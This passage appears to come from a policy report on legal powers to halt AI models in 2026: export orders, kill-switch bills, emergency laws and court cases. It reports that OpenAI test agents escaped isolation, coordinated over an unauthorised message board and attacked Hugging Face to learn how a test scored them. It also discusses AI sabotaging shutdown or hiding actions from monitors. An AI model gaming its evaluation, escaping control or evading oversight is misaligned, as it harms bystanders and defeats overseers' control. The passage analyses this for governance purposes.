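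Members of Congress objected on similar grounds. A letter to Lutnick from the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) called the order a significant new use of export controls that raised questions for the whole industry. At Kessler's hearing, Representative Gregory Meeks complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Anthropic said it wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent process set out in statute.

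Rasser argues that the process failed regardless of the officials' motives, because they had few options between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown. An appropriate response to a narrow jailbreak might have been a patch and closer monitoring, followed by a suspension if the patch failed.

### What the order meant abroad

Foreign governments and companies had wanted access to Mythos since April so they could find vulnerabilities in their own software before attackers did. The order ended access for those that had it, whether or not they were suspected of wrongdoing. American organisations regained access first. On 30 June, with the controls no longer in force, Anthropic was still coordinating with the US government on when its international partners could regain access.

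The order was still in force when Amodei and Trump attended the G7 summit in France on 17 June. Amodei sat beside the French president, Emmanuel Macron, and reportedly urged leaders not to diverge in how they regulate AI.

In *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, writes that other countries can either build on American models that Washington could cut off at any time or use domestic and open-source models, many of them Chinese, that are a step behind. He thinks some will accept weaker models for the sake of independence. Rasser adds that Chinese models are already cheaper, so each unpredictable shutdown gives customers another reason to switch. Frequent shutdowns could also make later ones less effective, because nobody can recall the open models that customers download instead.

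### Voluntary testing and the delay of GPT-5.6

Ten days before the letter, Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could work with officials to choose those partners.

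Under section 3(c) of the executive order, nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licence or clearance for releasing AI models. But section 5 leaves agencies' existing legal powers untouched, and Lutnick relied on one of them. The letter to Anthropic therefore contradicted the order's spirit more clearly than its wording. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that a voluntary scheme leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part.

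Before the framework existed, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its release. OpenAI complied on 26 June, but wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process shouldn't become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including cyber defenders.

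CAISI ran more tests while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given the company a green light, and OpenAI announced a public launch for 9 July (*Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026)). A White House official disputed this, saying, "No such permission is required or granted." The delay lasted about two weeks, and nobody lost a tool they relied on because GPT-5.6 had not yet been released to the public.

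### Whether the United States now licenses AI models

The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the executive order created a compulsory approval system from the start, and that the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 confirmed it. Adam Conner makes the fullest case for this view in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He argues that the government sets the standard a model must meet, chooses who gets early access and influences when the public can use the model. Conner thinks a company can't freely refuse to take part after seeing what happened to Anthropic.

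According to S&P Global, a member of Congress asked Kessler whether the government could make the next developer cooperate with a voluntary scheme. He replied that developers had now seen that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to restrict their models if they did not join.

The White House says that testing remains voluntary and that companies decide when to release their models. No published rule penalises a developer for declining testing, and two cases in one month are limited evidence of a permanent system. OpenAI also called its delay voluntary, according to Fortune (2026), but it said it would have preferred a wider release, and it chose to delay two weeks after the government had forced a competitor's best models offline. The arrangement still seems to work like licensing for the most capable models, at least while developers believe the threat of government action.

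An ordinary licensing law would at least give companies published criteria, a deadline and a way to appeal. The administration finalised its framework for testing AI models in August but hadn't released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In October, Conner (2026) still couldn't establish which models the framework covered, who had seen it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with other governments (*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*). Hospitals and banks therefore can't tell what would lead the administration to withdraw a model they are considering.

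## Emergency powers for governments to halt AI

Commerce could use export law in June 2026 only because the models had foreign users. Emergency laws don't depend on foreign users. They let a government act quickly against many kinds of danger, usually after a formal finding that an emergency exists. A few are broad enough that ministers or a president might try to use them against an AI model.

### Laws written for other emergencies

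| Law | Who invokes it | What they must find |
|---|---|---|
| US International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) | President | An "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad |
| US Defense Production Act | President | That the action promotes national defence; to control civilian supplies, also that a material is scarce and essential |
| Section 706 of the US Communications Act | President | War or a threat of war, for wired networks; any national emergency, for radio |
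| UK Civil Contingencies Act 2004 | The King on ministers' advice, or a senior minister if waiting would cause serious delay | That an emergency has happened or is about to, that action is urgent, and that existing law may not be enough |

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the president block transactions in property, or its use, if a foreign country or citizen has an interest in it. This power is much easier to use against a Chinese chatbot than an American model. To halt an American model, a president could argue that foreign hackers were the threat and that the developer's foreign investors or customers had an interest in the model. But if the model was harming American patients because of a defect, the threat wouldn't come from abroad, as the law requires. IEEPA also exempts "informational materials", which may include a chatbot's answers. Judges relied on that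 exemption in 2020 when they blocked a ban on TikTok.

Congress wrote the Defense Production Act to make companies produce things. The president can require a firm to fill defence orders first, and can allocate materials, services and facilities. In theory, he could assign all of a developer's servers to military work, leaving none for the dangerous model. That would be a strange use of a law about supply, and the developer might rent other servers. The Act has been more useful for getting information. In 2023, President Biden used it to make developers share the results of safety tests on their most powerful models, under an order that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

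Section 706 of the US Communications Act allows the president to close facilities for "wire communication" after proclaiming a war or the threat of one. A government lawyer could argue that a data centre qualifies because it sends its answers over cables, but computing an answer isn't the same as transmitting it. Closing the data centre's connections would also cut off everything else it hosts.

The British law is the best fit of the four. Its definition of an emergency includes a threat of serious damage to human welfare through disruption of health services, energy, communications or the supply of money. Ministers can make regulations that prohibit particular activities, so they could plausibly order hospitals or a British data centre to stop running a model, even before the model had hurt anyone. The regulations must be proportionate. They lapse within seven days of reaching Parliament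 unless both Houses approve them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones. The government chose not to use these powers even for COVID-19, so it might hesitate to use them to stop an AI model. It also couldn't enforce the regulations against servers abroad, such as those in Virginia.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The main American proposal for a dedicated power to halt AI is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), or H.R. 9917. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in the House on 23 July. Lieu published a draft dated 13 July. Congress had not passed the bill by October, when Perez found no federal law on stopping AI.

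#### Companies and systems covered

The bill applies to a company that offers a covered AI system to others through a hosted service or similar interface and earned at least $500 million from such technology in the previous year, counting its affiliates. Developing the system must have taken computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices. The Secretary of Homeland Security would update these definitions within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year after.

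A start-up with a very dangerous model and few customers would therefore fall outside the bill, at least until the Secretary changed the definitions. A company that only released its model for download would probably fall outside it too. This exclusion is sensible for a shutdown power, since the company couldn't disable the downloaded copies, but it leaves some dangerous models that the government couldn't order anyone to shut down.

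Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from producing answers, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut down the whole system. The Secretary would also have to consider requiring milder options, such as slowing the system, disabling one capability, or moving the operations that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. For the model that dropped "not" from medical records, moving hospitals to the earlier version would be much better than a shutdown.

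#### What counts as an incident

The Secretary could issue an emergency order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

- the system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- it behaves in a way its developer or operator didn't intend, and causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million of economic damage;
- it conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
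- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

Only the second kind requires harm. A model caught hiding its actions from a monitor would qualify even if it had hurt nobody, so the Secretary could sometimes act before a disaster. The fourth kind is so broad that it might include a coding agent that ignored an instruction in a hospital's computer system. A Secretary looking for an excuse to act could probably find one in the failures of any widely used agent.

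The list is also too narrow in places. It wouldn't have authorised the order against Anthropic in June, when officials feared what hackers might do with a jailbreak but no covered incident had happened. It also suits ordinary errors poorly. A model that drops the word "not" isn't obviously pursuing a goal of its own, so the Secretary might have to wait until ten people had died. Under the bill, companies might have to be technically able to take measures against a "credible risk" of an incident, but the Secretary would have no power to order those measures at that stage.

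#### From the order to an appeal

The Secretary must consult the commerce secretary and the Director of National Intelligence before issuing an order. The Secretary would act through the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of Homeland Security that protects computer networks.

The order must be proportionate to "the nature and immediacy" of the incident. This compares the order with the danger but not explicitly with the cost of stopping, so it covers only half of the *C*/*H* calculation. The bill requires the Secretary to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when writing the general rules on shutdown capability, but it doesn't repeat that requirement for emergency orders. It also doesn't require the Secretary to ask the health department or the bank regulators what would happen if the model became unavailable.

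Once a company receives an order, it must, as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and operating records, tell operators and users how the order affects them, and confirm to the Secretary that it has complied. CISA then checks this by audit, inspection or other means. Keeping the weights makes the stop reversible, unlike the FTC's orders to delete models, and keeping the records lets investigators work out what went wrong.

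The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider the order, but must keep obeying it in the meantime. The Secretary then has five days to reply, and failing to reply counts as a refusal. Separately, the company has 60 days from receiving the order to ask the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, to review it. The bill gives hospitals and banks that lose access to the model no right to ask for reconsideration, although they may know more than the company about the harm the shutdown is causing.

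Disobeying an emergency order could bring a fine of up to $20 million a day, after notice and a hearing. A developer with revenue of $20 billion a year takes in about $55 million a day, so it could pay the fine and still keep most of its revenue. The bill also lets the Secretary ask the attorney general to sue, and a court order would be much harder to ignore than the fine.

#### What the bill leaves out

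An order under the bill has no expiry date, whereas Britain's emergency regulations run out after 30 days. The Secretary never has to explain why the danger continues, and the bill doesn't list what the company must do to restart. The Secretary must send Congress a report on each order, but the bill sets no deadline for it.

An expiry date would also make it easier to justify acting early. Suppose shutting down a widely used model costs $200 million a day and the danger, if real, would do $100 billion of harm. If three days are enough to test and fix the model, the stop costs $600 million and is worthwhile if the probability of danger is above 0.6%. A thirty-day stop costs $6 billion and is worthwhile only above 6%. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that a law should let officials order a short stop on thin evidence and require better evidence to extend it, whereas H.R. 9917 applies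 the same standard to both.

The bill also provides no compensation to the developer or to businesses that relied on the model, even if the order was a mistake.

### The Hugging Face intrusion as a test case

Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that Lieu cited the July intrusion into Hugging Face as a reason the bill was urgent. The bill probably would not have applied to that intrusion.

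The case would easily count as a loss-of-control scenario if testing were not excluded. OpenAI's agents were supposed to work in isolation, but Perez reports that they exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a message board nobody had authorised. Investigators from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to understand how the test was scoring the agents. OpenAI clearly didn't intend the agents to pursue that goal, so the case would otherwise qualify.

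But the bill counts an incident only if it occurs "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the agents were taking part in a structured test of their hacking skills. OpenAI could argue that everything the agents did during the test was part of it.

The government's best reply is that the test legally ended when the agents escaped, because the bill defines red-teaming as structured testing in a controlled environment, and someone else's servers aren't OpenAI's controlled environment. But the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define. Since red-teaming already means testing in a controlled environment, "other" testing may include tests outside one, and the exclusion would then cover the escape.

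The exclusion has a good purpose. Developers deliberately provoke models into deceiving monitors and resisting shutdown so they can find these faults before customers do. If provoking this behavior in the laboratory could bring a shutdown order, companies would have a reason to test less. The draft is also dated eight days before OpenAI disclosed the intrusion, so it may have been written without any thought of a test that attacked a bystander. The draft could fix the problem by ending the exclusion as soon as a system affects anyone who hasn't agreed to take part.

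It is also unclear whether unreleased models are covered. A covered company must make "such technology" available to others and earn its revenue from it. If "such technology" means AI systems of this general kind, OpenAI qualifies through ChatGPT, but if it means the particular model, one that OpenAI was only testing internally might not count.

Even a perfectly drafted power would have done little to stop this intrusion. The Secretary wouldn't have known which company to order until OpenAI traced the intrusion, four days after Hugging Face had ended it. The power could have been useful afterwards, to make OpenAI pause similar tests until it had contained them better.

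### The British amendment

Britain's version began as an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the rules on protecting essential services from cyberattacks. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed it with help from the campaign group ControlAI, which makes its case in *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. Conservative, Plaid Cymru and independent MPs also signed it.

UK Parliament's *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026) gives the text, known as new clause 12. It wouldn't create the power by itself. It would let ministers make regulations under which the Secretary of State could order the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system running in one, if there were reasonable grounds to believe three things:

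- something had compromised the security or operation of an important computer network;
- the use of an AI system had caused or contributed to this;
- the compromise posed a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption of essential services or severe harm to human life.

This evidential standard is easier to meet than the American one, because the Secretary of State needs only reasonable grounds for belief, while the US Secretary must determine that an incident has occurred. The Secretary of State can also act before the catastrophe starts, although some compromise of a network must already exist. The clause covers only AI systems available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to providers of essential services, so it probably wouldn't cover a model still in internal testing.

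| | AI Kill Switch Act | UK new clause 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Report to legislators | Required, with no deadline | Within seven days, with reasons, and ministers must try to arrange a debate |
| Preparation | Technical ability to stop | The same, plus secure channels and regular exercises |
| Restart | No conditions | Data centres must report the incident and take steps to prevent another |
| Compensation | None | High Court may order it in some cases |
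| Expiry | None | None |

Compensation and the special right to go to the High Court apply only when ministers use enforcement powers, such as closing premises, against an operator they suspect of breaking the regulations. The clause doesn't extend them to the original shutdown order, so an operator that obeyed immediately might be worse off than one that refused. The operator that obeyed could presumably still seek ordinary judicial review.

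Shutting down a whole data centre to stop a dangerous agent would often be a mistake, because the same building might host a hospital's appointment system and a supermarket's payroll. In the Commons debate recorded in Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), a Liberal Democrat speaker said that about 55% of central government organisations had put over 60% of their computing in the cloud, mostly with two American companies. An order against one building could therefore disrupt public services unrelated to AI.

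#### What happened to the amendment

The Commons debated the clause on 16 June 2026, but the bill went to the Lords without it. Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, proposed similar powers there, calling them a "vital safety net" against a runaway system, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*.

The UK government rejected the idea of a "kill switch" for dangerous AI in September. Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026) quotes the Cabinet Office telling the BBC that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off", because blocking models at home wouldn't stop people from developing or misusing them elsewhere. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, agreed that switching off access would do little to protect the British from a superintelligence built in America.

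The government is right about dangers from abroad, which also limit what a European withdrawal can achieve. But its objection doesn't apply to a faulty model that British hospitals are using to triage patients. The objection is therefore a reason to expect less of a national off switch, but a weak reason to do without one.

Ministers haven't rejected every new power over AI. A week earlier, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported that they were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks. On 12 October they announced a specialist team for major incidents involving AI agents. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), they also promised to look at how companies could report near misses, and acknowledged that an incident involving agents could spread faster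 than the incidents governments are designed to handle.

Soon afterwards the government tabled its own clause to the bill. Smith (2026) complains in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Inspection is different from a shutdown, but it would help with a weakness of both kill-switch proposals, which let a minister stop a system but provide little means of knowing when to do so.

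### Powers already in force, and one that California vetoed

South Korea has had a general power to stop AI since 2020. Its Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization lets the head of a central government agency request an "emergency shutdown" of an AI technology or service when this is necessary to prevent urgent harm to someone's life or body. The company must comply unless it has a legitimate reason not to. Officials can make the request before an incident occurs, whereas H.R. 9917 would require them to wait for one. But in an emergency, the company and the government could argue at length over what counts as a "legitimate reason". A hospital supplier might say that patients needed its system, for example, and the Act doesn't settle whether that would be a legitimate reason.

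South Korea's newer AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, works more like ordinary regulation. The science minister can order a company to stop or correct a breach of the Act. The maximum fine for ignoring the order is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), a trivial amount for a large developer.

Vietnam's AI law took effect in March 2026. After a serious incident, the developer or provider must urgently fix, suspend or withdraw the system and inform the authorities. Officials can also require a suspension, withdrawal or new assessment "when necessary". This wording gives them broad discretion with little guidance, and the law doesn't require them to weigh the harm that a suspension would do. An American developer with no office in Vietnam might respond to an order as DeepSeek responded to Italy's.

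In China, regulators can order a company to suspend a generative AI service if it refuses to correct a breach of the rules or if the breach is serious. They can also have foreign services that don't comply blocked. During a major security incident, the Cybersecurity Law allows officials to restrict network communications in a particular area with the approval of the State Council, China's cabinet. The Chinese state can therefore stop a system at more of the six sites than most governments can. But the rules on generative AI also require providers to control political content, and regulators can use the same suspension power to enforce those requirements, so we can't tell from the power alone how often officials would use it because a model was unsafe.

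California nearly adopted a shutdown requirement in 2024 with its bill SB 1047. If a model cost more than $100 million to train, its developer would have had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of training and of every copy it controlled. The developer would also have had to write down in advance the conditions in which it would do so, and consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. The bill gave no official a new emergency power to order a shutdown, so the attorney general would still have had to go to court.

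Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He argued that a threshold based on size and cost would miss smaller specialised models that might be just as dangerous, and so give the public a false sense of security. The same criticism applies to the $100 million threshold in H.R. 9917, although the Secretary could adjust it every year.

### Whether governments should have an explicit power

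Without a law for halting AI, officials in an emergency will stretch existing laws, which distorts the orders they issue. The June order, for example, depended on users' nationality because it was based on export law. As Perez points out, neither that order nor Hugging Face's defence against OpenAI's agents rested on a law designed for stopping AI. An explicit power could specify in advance the official responsible, the evidence required and the route of appeal, and hospitals could rehearse for its use.

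Emergency government powers would help with the conflicts of interest that make developers slow to halt their own systems, because a company that is ordered to stop doesn't have to justify the lost sales to its shareholders.

The most serious objection is that a government might use the power against companies it dislikes, which is plausible given the administration's feud with Anthropic. Under H.R. 9917, a cabinet member whom the president can dismiss makes the decision in consultation with two officials who also serve the president, and the bill defines loss of control loosely. Supporters can reply that the president already has a less accountable method, since the June letter came with no published evidence and no report to Congress. This reply holds only if the new power replaces the old one. The bill leaves export controls untouched, so a president who wanted to punish a developer could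 still use the law with fewer safeguards.

The suspicion extends to other countries. Politico cites a Reuters report that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked American diplomats to push back on talk of a "kill switch" on US technology. A statute with that name won't help them, though customers abroad might prefer a published procedure to another letter sent without warning.

Honest officials could also be wrong. CISA's expertise is in computer networks, while the government's main AI testing body, CAISI, belongs to the commerce department. Under H.R. 9917, the Secretary who made the mistake also reconsiders it. Britain has an advantage here because its AI Security Institute tests the most advanced models itself and, according to Narayan (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, has more than 100 technical specialists. A better law would require the official to get a written assessment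 from a body like this, even if it is only a page long in the first few hours, and to publish as much of it as possible later.

Businesses worry more about losing the systems they depend on. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) discusses the difficulty of keeping companies running after a shutdown order. A-Team Insight warns that officials who don't know which services depend on a system may have to choose between leaving a dangerous system running and cutting off services far beyond the incident. It adds that an order in one country might stop one part of a system while the model or its backup kept running in another. Milder orders reduce the disruption. A government could limit what agents may do while leaving the model available for reading X-rays, or exempt hospitals and emergency services listed in advance. But this is possible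 only if deployers have recorded how they use the model, and many probably haven't.

Finally, an off switch could attract attackers. Someone who forged a shutdown order could disable thousands of organisations at once, perhaps on the day of another attack. The danger is easy to exaggerate for hosted models, because developers can already switch them off and a skilled intruder could try to abuse that ability today. Neither proposal requires ministers to be able to shut systems down directly. H.R. 9917 leaves the company to carry out the order, and new clause 12 calls for secure channels and regular exercises, which would give staff practice in telling real orders from fake ones.

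Secure channels don't help if the order is genuine but the incident behind it was staged. A hostile state could trick a widely used agent into concealing its actions or attacking a network, then wait for the American government to shut the model down. The attacker would need to fool only the agent, since officials might order the shutdown after seeing a frightening log. They would be less likely to make that mistake if they could first block the compromised accounts and see whether the attack stopped.

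## Courts ordering suspensions and reviewing them

A court can suspend an AI system, or undo a suspension that a government has ordered, only if someone sues. Court orders account for about a sixth of the stops that Perez counted. Lawsuits challenging a government's decision to stop AI are newer, and at least three arose in 2026 from the disputes over Anthropic's models.

### Who can ask for a stop

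To sue in a US federal court, a claimant needs standing, which means an actual or imminent injury that the defendant caused and a court order would remedy. A general fear of AI isn't enough, and even a past injury may not be enough for an injunction. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), police had choked a motorist until he lost consciousness. The Supreme Court let him seek damages but not an injunction against chokeholds, because he couldn't show that the police were likely to choke him again. A patient who was once wrongly sent home because of a triage model's error could meet the same objection. A patients' group whose members use the hospital every week would have a better case. State attorneys general can often sue under consumer protection law without any injury of their own.

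The claimant also needs a legal right that the system violates, such as a right under privacy, discrimination or product liability law, because danger alone isn't a ground for suing.

A trial can take years, so a claimant who wants a quick stop asks for a preliminary injunction. Under *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the claimant must show that:

- it is likely to win the case;
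- it is likely to suffer irreparable harm in the meantime;
- the balance of hardships favours it;
- an injunction is in the public interest.

In an emergency, a judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours and without hearing the other side, but it normally lasts no more than 14 days.

In *Winter*, environmental groups wanted to restrict the US Navy's use of sonar in training off California because it could injure whales. The Supreme Court lifted the restrictions that the Navy had challenged, without deciding whether the Navy had broken the law. It held that even if the whales were likely to be injured, the public interest in well-trained crews outweighed that harm. It also rejected the lower courts' view that a "possibility" of irreparable harm was enough for a preliminary injunction.

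That makes the test a poor fit for unlikely catastrophes. In the earlier example, a 10% probability of danger was five times the level at which society should suspend the model. A judge could still find that a 10% chance of harm isn't "likely" and refuse an injunction. The claimant could argue that exposure to a grave risk is itself an injury, but courts only sometimes accept that argument.

An injunction may also protect very few people. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that federal courts should normally give claimants no broader relief than they need. A patient who won a case over a triage model might get an order covering only her care.

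### How other people's reliance enters the test

Judge Richard Posner expressed the trade-off as a formula in *American Hospital Supply v. Hospital Products* (1986). Let *w* be the probability that the claimant will win the case, *L* the irreparable loss to the claimant if the judge wrongly refuses an injunction, and *D* the loss to the defendant if the judge wrongly grants one. The judge should grant it if

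*wL* > (1 − *w*)*D*.

Here *w* measures the strength of the legal case, not the probability that the system is dangerous.

Suppose patients who sue over a model stand to lose $100 million, and its developer would lose $50 million from a suspension. The judge should grant the injunction if *w* is above 33%. If the suspension would also cost hospitals and banks $500 million, and the judge counts that loss under the public interest, *w* has to exceed 85%. Reliance can therefore protect a system from all but the strongest claims. The model may also be endangering patients who haven't sued, and the judge should count their losses in favor of the injunction. A judge who hears only from businesses that use the model will require too high a *w*.

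### The BlackBerry dispute

In 2006 a patent case nearly shut down a service that much of the US government used every day. Research In Motion (RIM), a Canadian company, provided mobile email to about three million Americans through its BlackBerry devices. NTP, a small Virginia company that held patents on wireless email but made no products, sued RIM in 2001 and won a jury verdict in 2002. In August 2003 Judge James Spencer awarded NTP $53.7 million and ordered RIM to stop infringing, but put the injunction on hold during the appeal. The appeals court upheld most of the verdict in 2005 and sent the injunction back to Spencer.

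The US government wasn't a party to the case, but it told the court how much its staff depended on BlackBerry. A federal statute already barred injunctions against the use of a patent by or for the government, and NTP was willing to exempt officials and emergency workers. But the Justice Department doubted that RIM could cut off everyone else without cutting off the government too, and asked for about three months to draw up a list of exempt users. Anthropic had a similar problem in June 2026, when it couldn't sort its users by nationality.

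At a hearing on 24 February 2006, Spencer declined to shut the service down immediately and expressed surprise that the companies had left such an important decision to a court. RIM settled a week later for $612.5 million, more than eleven times the 2003 award, although it had kept using the technology since then. The Patent Office had been rejecting NTP's patents, so RIM paid for rights that might soon have disappeared. RIM's customers relied on the service, which made the judge reluctant to order a shutdown and increased the amount RIM would pay to avoid one.

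Two months later, the Supreme Court ruled in *eBay v. MercExchange* that a patent owner who wins in court isn't automatically entitled to an injunction. The owner must show that it has suffered irreparable injury, that money wouldn't adequately compensate for it, that the balance of hardships favours an injunction, and that an injunction wouldn't harm the public interest. A company like NTP, which wanted licence fees, would now find it much harder to threaten a shutdown. But the claimant with the best legal case against an AI model could still be someone with no interest in its safety, such as a patent owner.

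### The deepwater drilling moratorium

On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing eleven workers and causing an enormous spill. On 28 May Ken Salazar, the interior secretary, imposed a six-month moratorium on drilling in water deeper than 500 feet, which stopped drilling on 33 other rigs. Investigators hadn't yet established why the safety equipment had failed, and Salazar feared other rigs might have the same weakness.

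Hornbeck Offshore Services, which ran supply boats for the rigs, sued on 7 June with other service companies. It had standing even though it didn't drill for oil, because the moratorium took away its customers' need for boats.

Judge Martin Feldman granted a preliminary injunction in *Hornbeck v. Salazar* on 22 June. In his view, the department hadn't explained why one rig's failure justified stopping all the others, or why it had drawn the line at 500 feet. He compared the moratorium to treating every airplane as dangerous because one was. The department's safety report had implied that a group of outside engineers supported the moratorium, but several had said publicly that they didn't.

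Feldman's comparison slightly understates the case for precaution. The FAA grounded every Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes, with good reason, because the aircraft shared a design. A blanket stop is easier to defend when everything it covers probably has the suspected fault. Copies of one AI model share nearly all their faults, so *Hornbeck* is a weak argument against suspending that model everywhere, though a much better one against suspending every company's models because one of them failed.

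#### What the injunction changed

Salazar announced on the day of the ruling that he would issue a new moratorium. On 8 July the appeals court refused to put the injunction on hold. Four days later Salazar withdrew the original order and replaced it with another, which ran until 30 November and came with a much fuller explanation. The new order described the rigs by their equipment instead of their depth, but stopped largely the same ones. In September the appeals court dismissed the government's appeal as moot, because the first moratorium no longer existed.

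The companies had won in court, but deepwater drilling hadn't resumed. Salazar lifted the second moratorium early, on 12 October 2010, but the department didn't approve a new well of the kind it had halted until the end of February 2011. Feldman held the department in contempt for defying him, but the appeals court reversed that finding in 2012, reasoning that he had blocked one particular order and hadn't forbidden the department to issue another.

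#### What the moratorium cost

In July 2010 the interior department's own staff thought the moratorium could eliminate about 23,000 jobs. By September a government report put the temporary loss at 8,000 to 12,000 jobs around the Gulf, and the fall in drilling companies' spending at about $1.8 billion. Employers had kept more workers than officials expected. The economist Joseph Aldy later found that employment in Louisiana's most oil-dependent parishes had risen overall, apparently because clean-up work and compensation payments offset the losses.

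Aldy's result combines the effects of the moratorium with those of the spill, and the clean-up work did little for boat companies that had lost their customers. Still, these figures vary so widely that a judge may have only a poor estimate of a suspension's cost after two weeks of argument. If the estimate of *C* is off by a factor of two, so is the social threshold.

### The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

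Anthropic filed challenges in two courts on 9 March 2026 because the Pentagon had designated it a supply-chain risk under two statutes. Only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, can review a decision under the 2018 supply-chain law. Anthropic challenged the other designation, along with the president's order to civilian agencies, before Judge Rita Lin in California.

#### The ruling in California

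Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March and, on 27 August, final judgment for Anthropic on most of its claims. The court accepted that judges owe the government deference on national security, but found that the government's reasons kept changing. Under Secretary Emil Michael declared on 17 March that Anthropic's leaders were "reasonably likely" to alter or shut off Claude before or during a military operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he dropped that claim and discussed only the risk from future updates. Hegseth had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude, which would have meant treating the company as essential to national security.

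Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, violating the First Amendment, and had denied the company a fair hearing. She refused the government's request for a seven-day delay before the permanent injunction took effect. Officials had complied with the preliminary injunction for five months without identifying any harm.

#### The ruling in Washington

The D.C. Circuit's *Order* (2026) of 8 April, by contrast, had denied Anthropic a stay, which would have suspended the designation during the case. The test for a stay closely resembles the *Winter* test. The judges agreed that Anthropic would probably suffer irreparable harm, since it could not recover lost revenue from the government even if it won. But they called this a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" and were unwilling to manage the military's choice of AI during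 a war.

They also cited Amodei's public statement that the designation wouldn't affect the "vast majority" of customers. A developer that reassures its customers after a stop can weaken its own request for urgent relief. A court might strike a different balance if a suspension also cut off hospitals and they told the court what they were losing.

On 25 September the same court rejected Anthropic's challenge by two votes to one. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the case depended on the meaning of "manipulate" in the statute's definition of a supply-chain risk. Anthropic argued that the word implied bad intentions because it appears beside "sabotage". The majority held that only the company's conduct mattered, not its motives. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress was worried about deceptive and subversive acts.

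CCIA, a trade association that backed Anthropic in the case, thinks the ruling could let the government coerce its suppliers. The ruling may also discourage developers from keeping the ability to restrict a dangerous model, a useful safeguard, because having that ability could make them count as a risk.

The majority was much more tolerant of a blanket measure than Feldman had been in *Hornbeck*. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority allowed Hegseth to make "a clean break" without examining every contractor's possible uses of Claude. This may be because the case, unlike *Hornbeck*, concerned the government's own suppliers and involved national security, on which judges are reluctant to second-guess officials.

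#### Where the cases stand

The two rulings are partly compatible. The statute in the California case defines risk more narrowly, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of that statute. But the courts disagree about why the Pentagon acted. Lin found that it was retaliating for Anthropic's public criticism, while the D.C. Circuit held that it acted because Anthropic refused to accept a contract term.

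On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse listed it as ongoing in mid-November. Lin's ruling was still in effect when the D.C. Circuit decided against Anthropic, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

As in *Hornbeck*, the claimant won an injunction but did not regain what it had lost. The second designation stayed in force throughout, Lin's order left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier, and by October the Pentagon had stopped using Claude. But the litigation helped other companies. Government lawyers said in court that contractors could keep using Claude for non-military work, the law firm Wiley reports, and later conceded that Hegseth's wider ban on doing business with Anthropic had no basis in statute.

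### Legion's challenge to the June order

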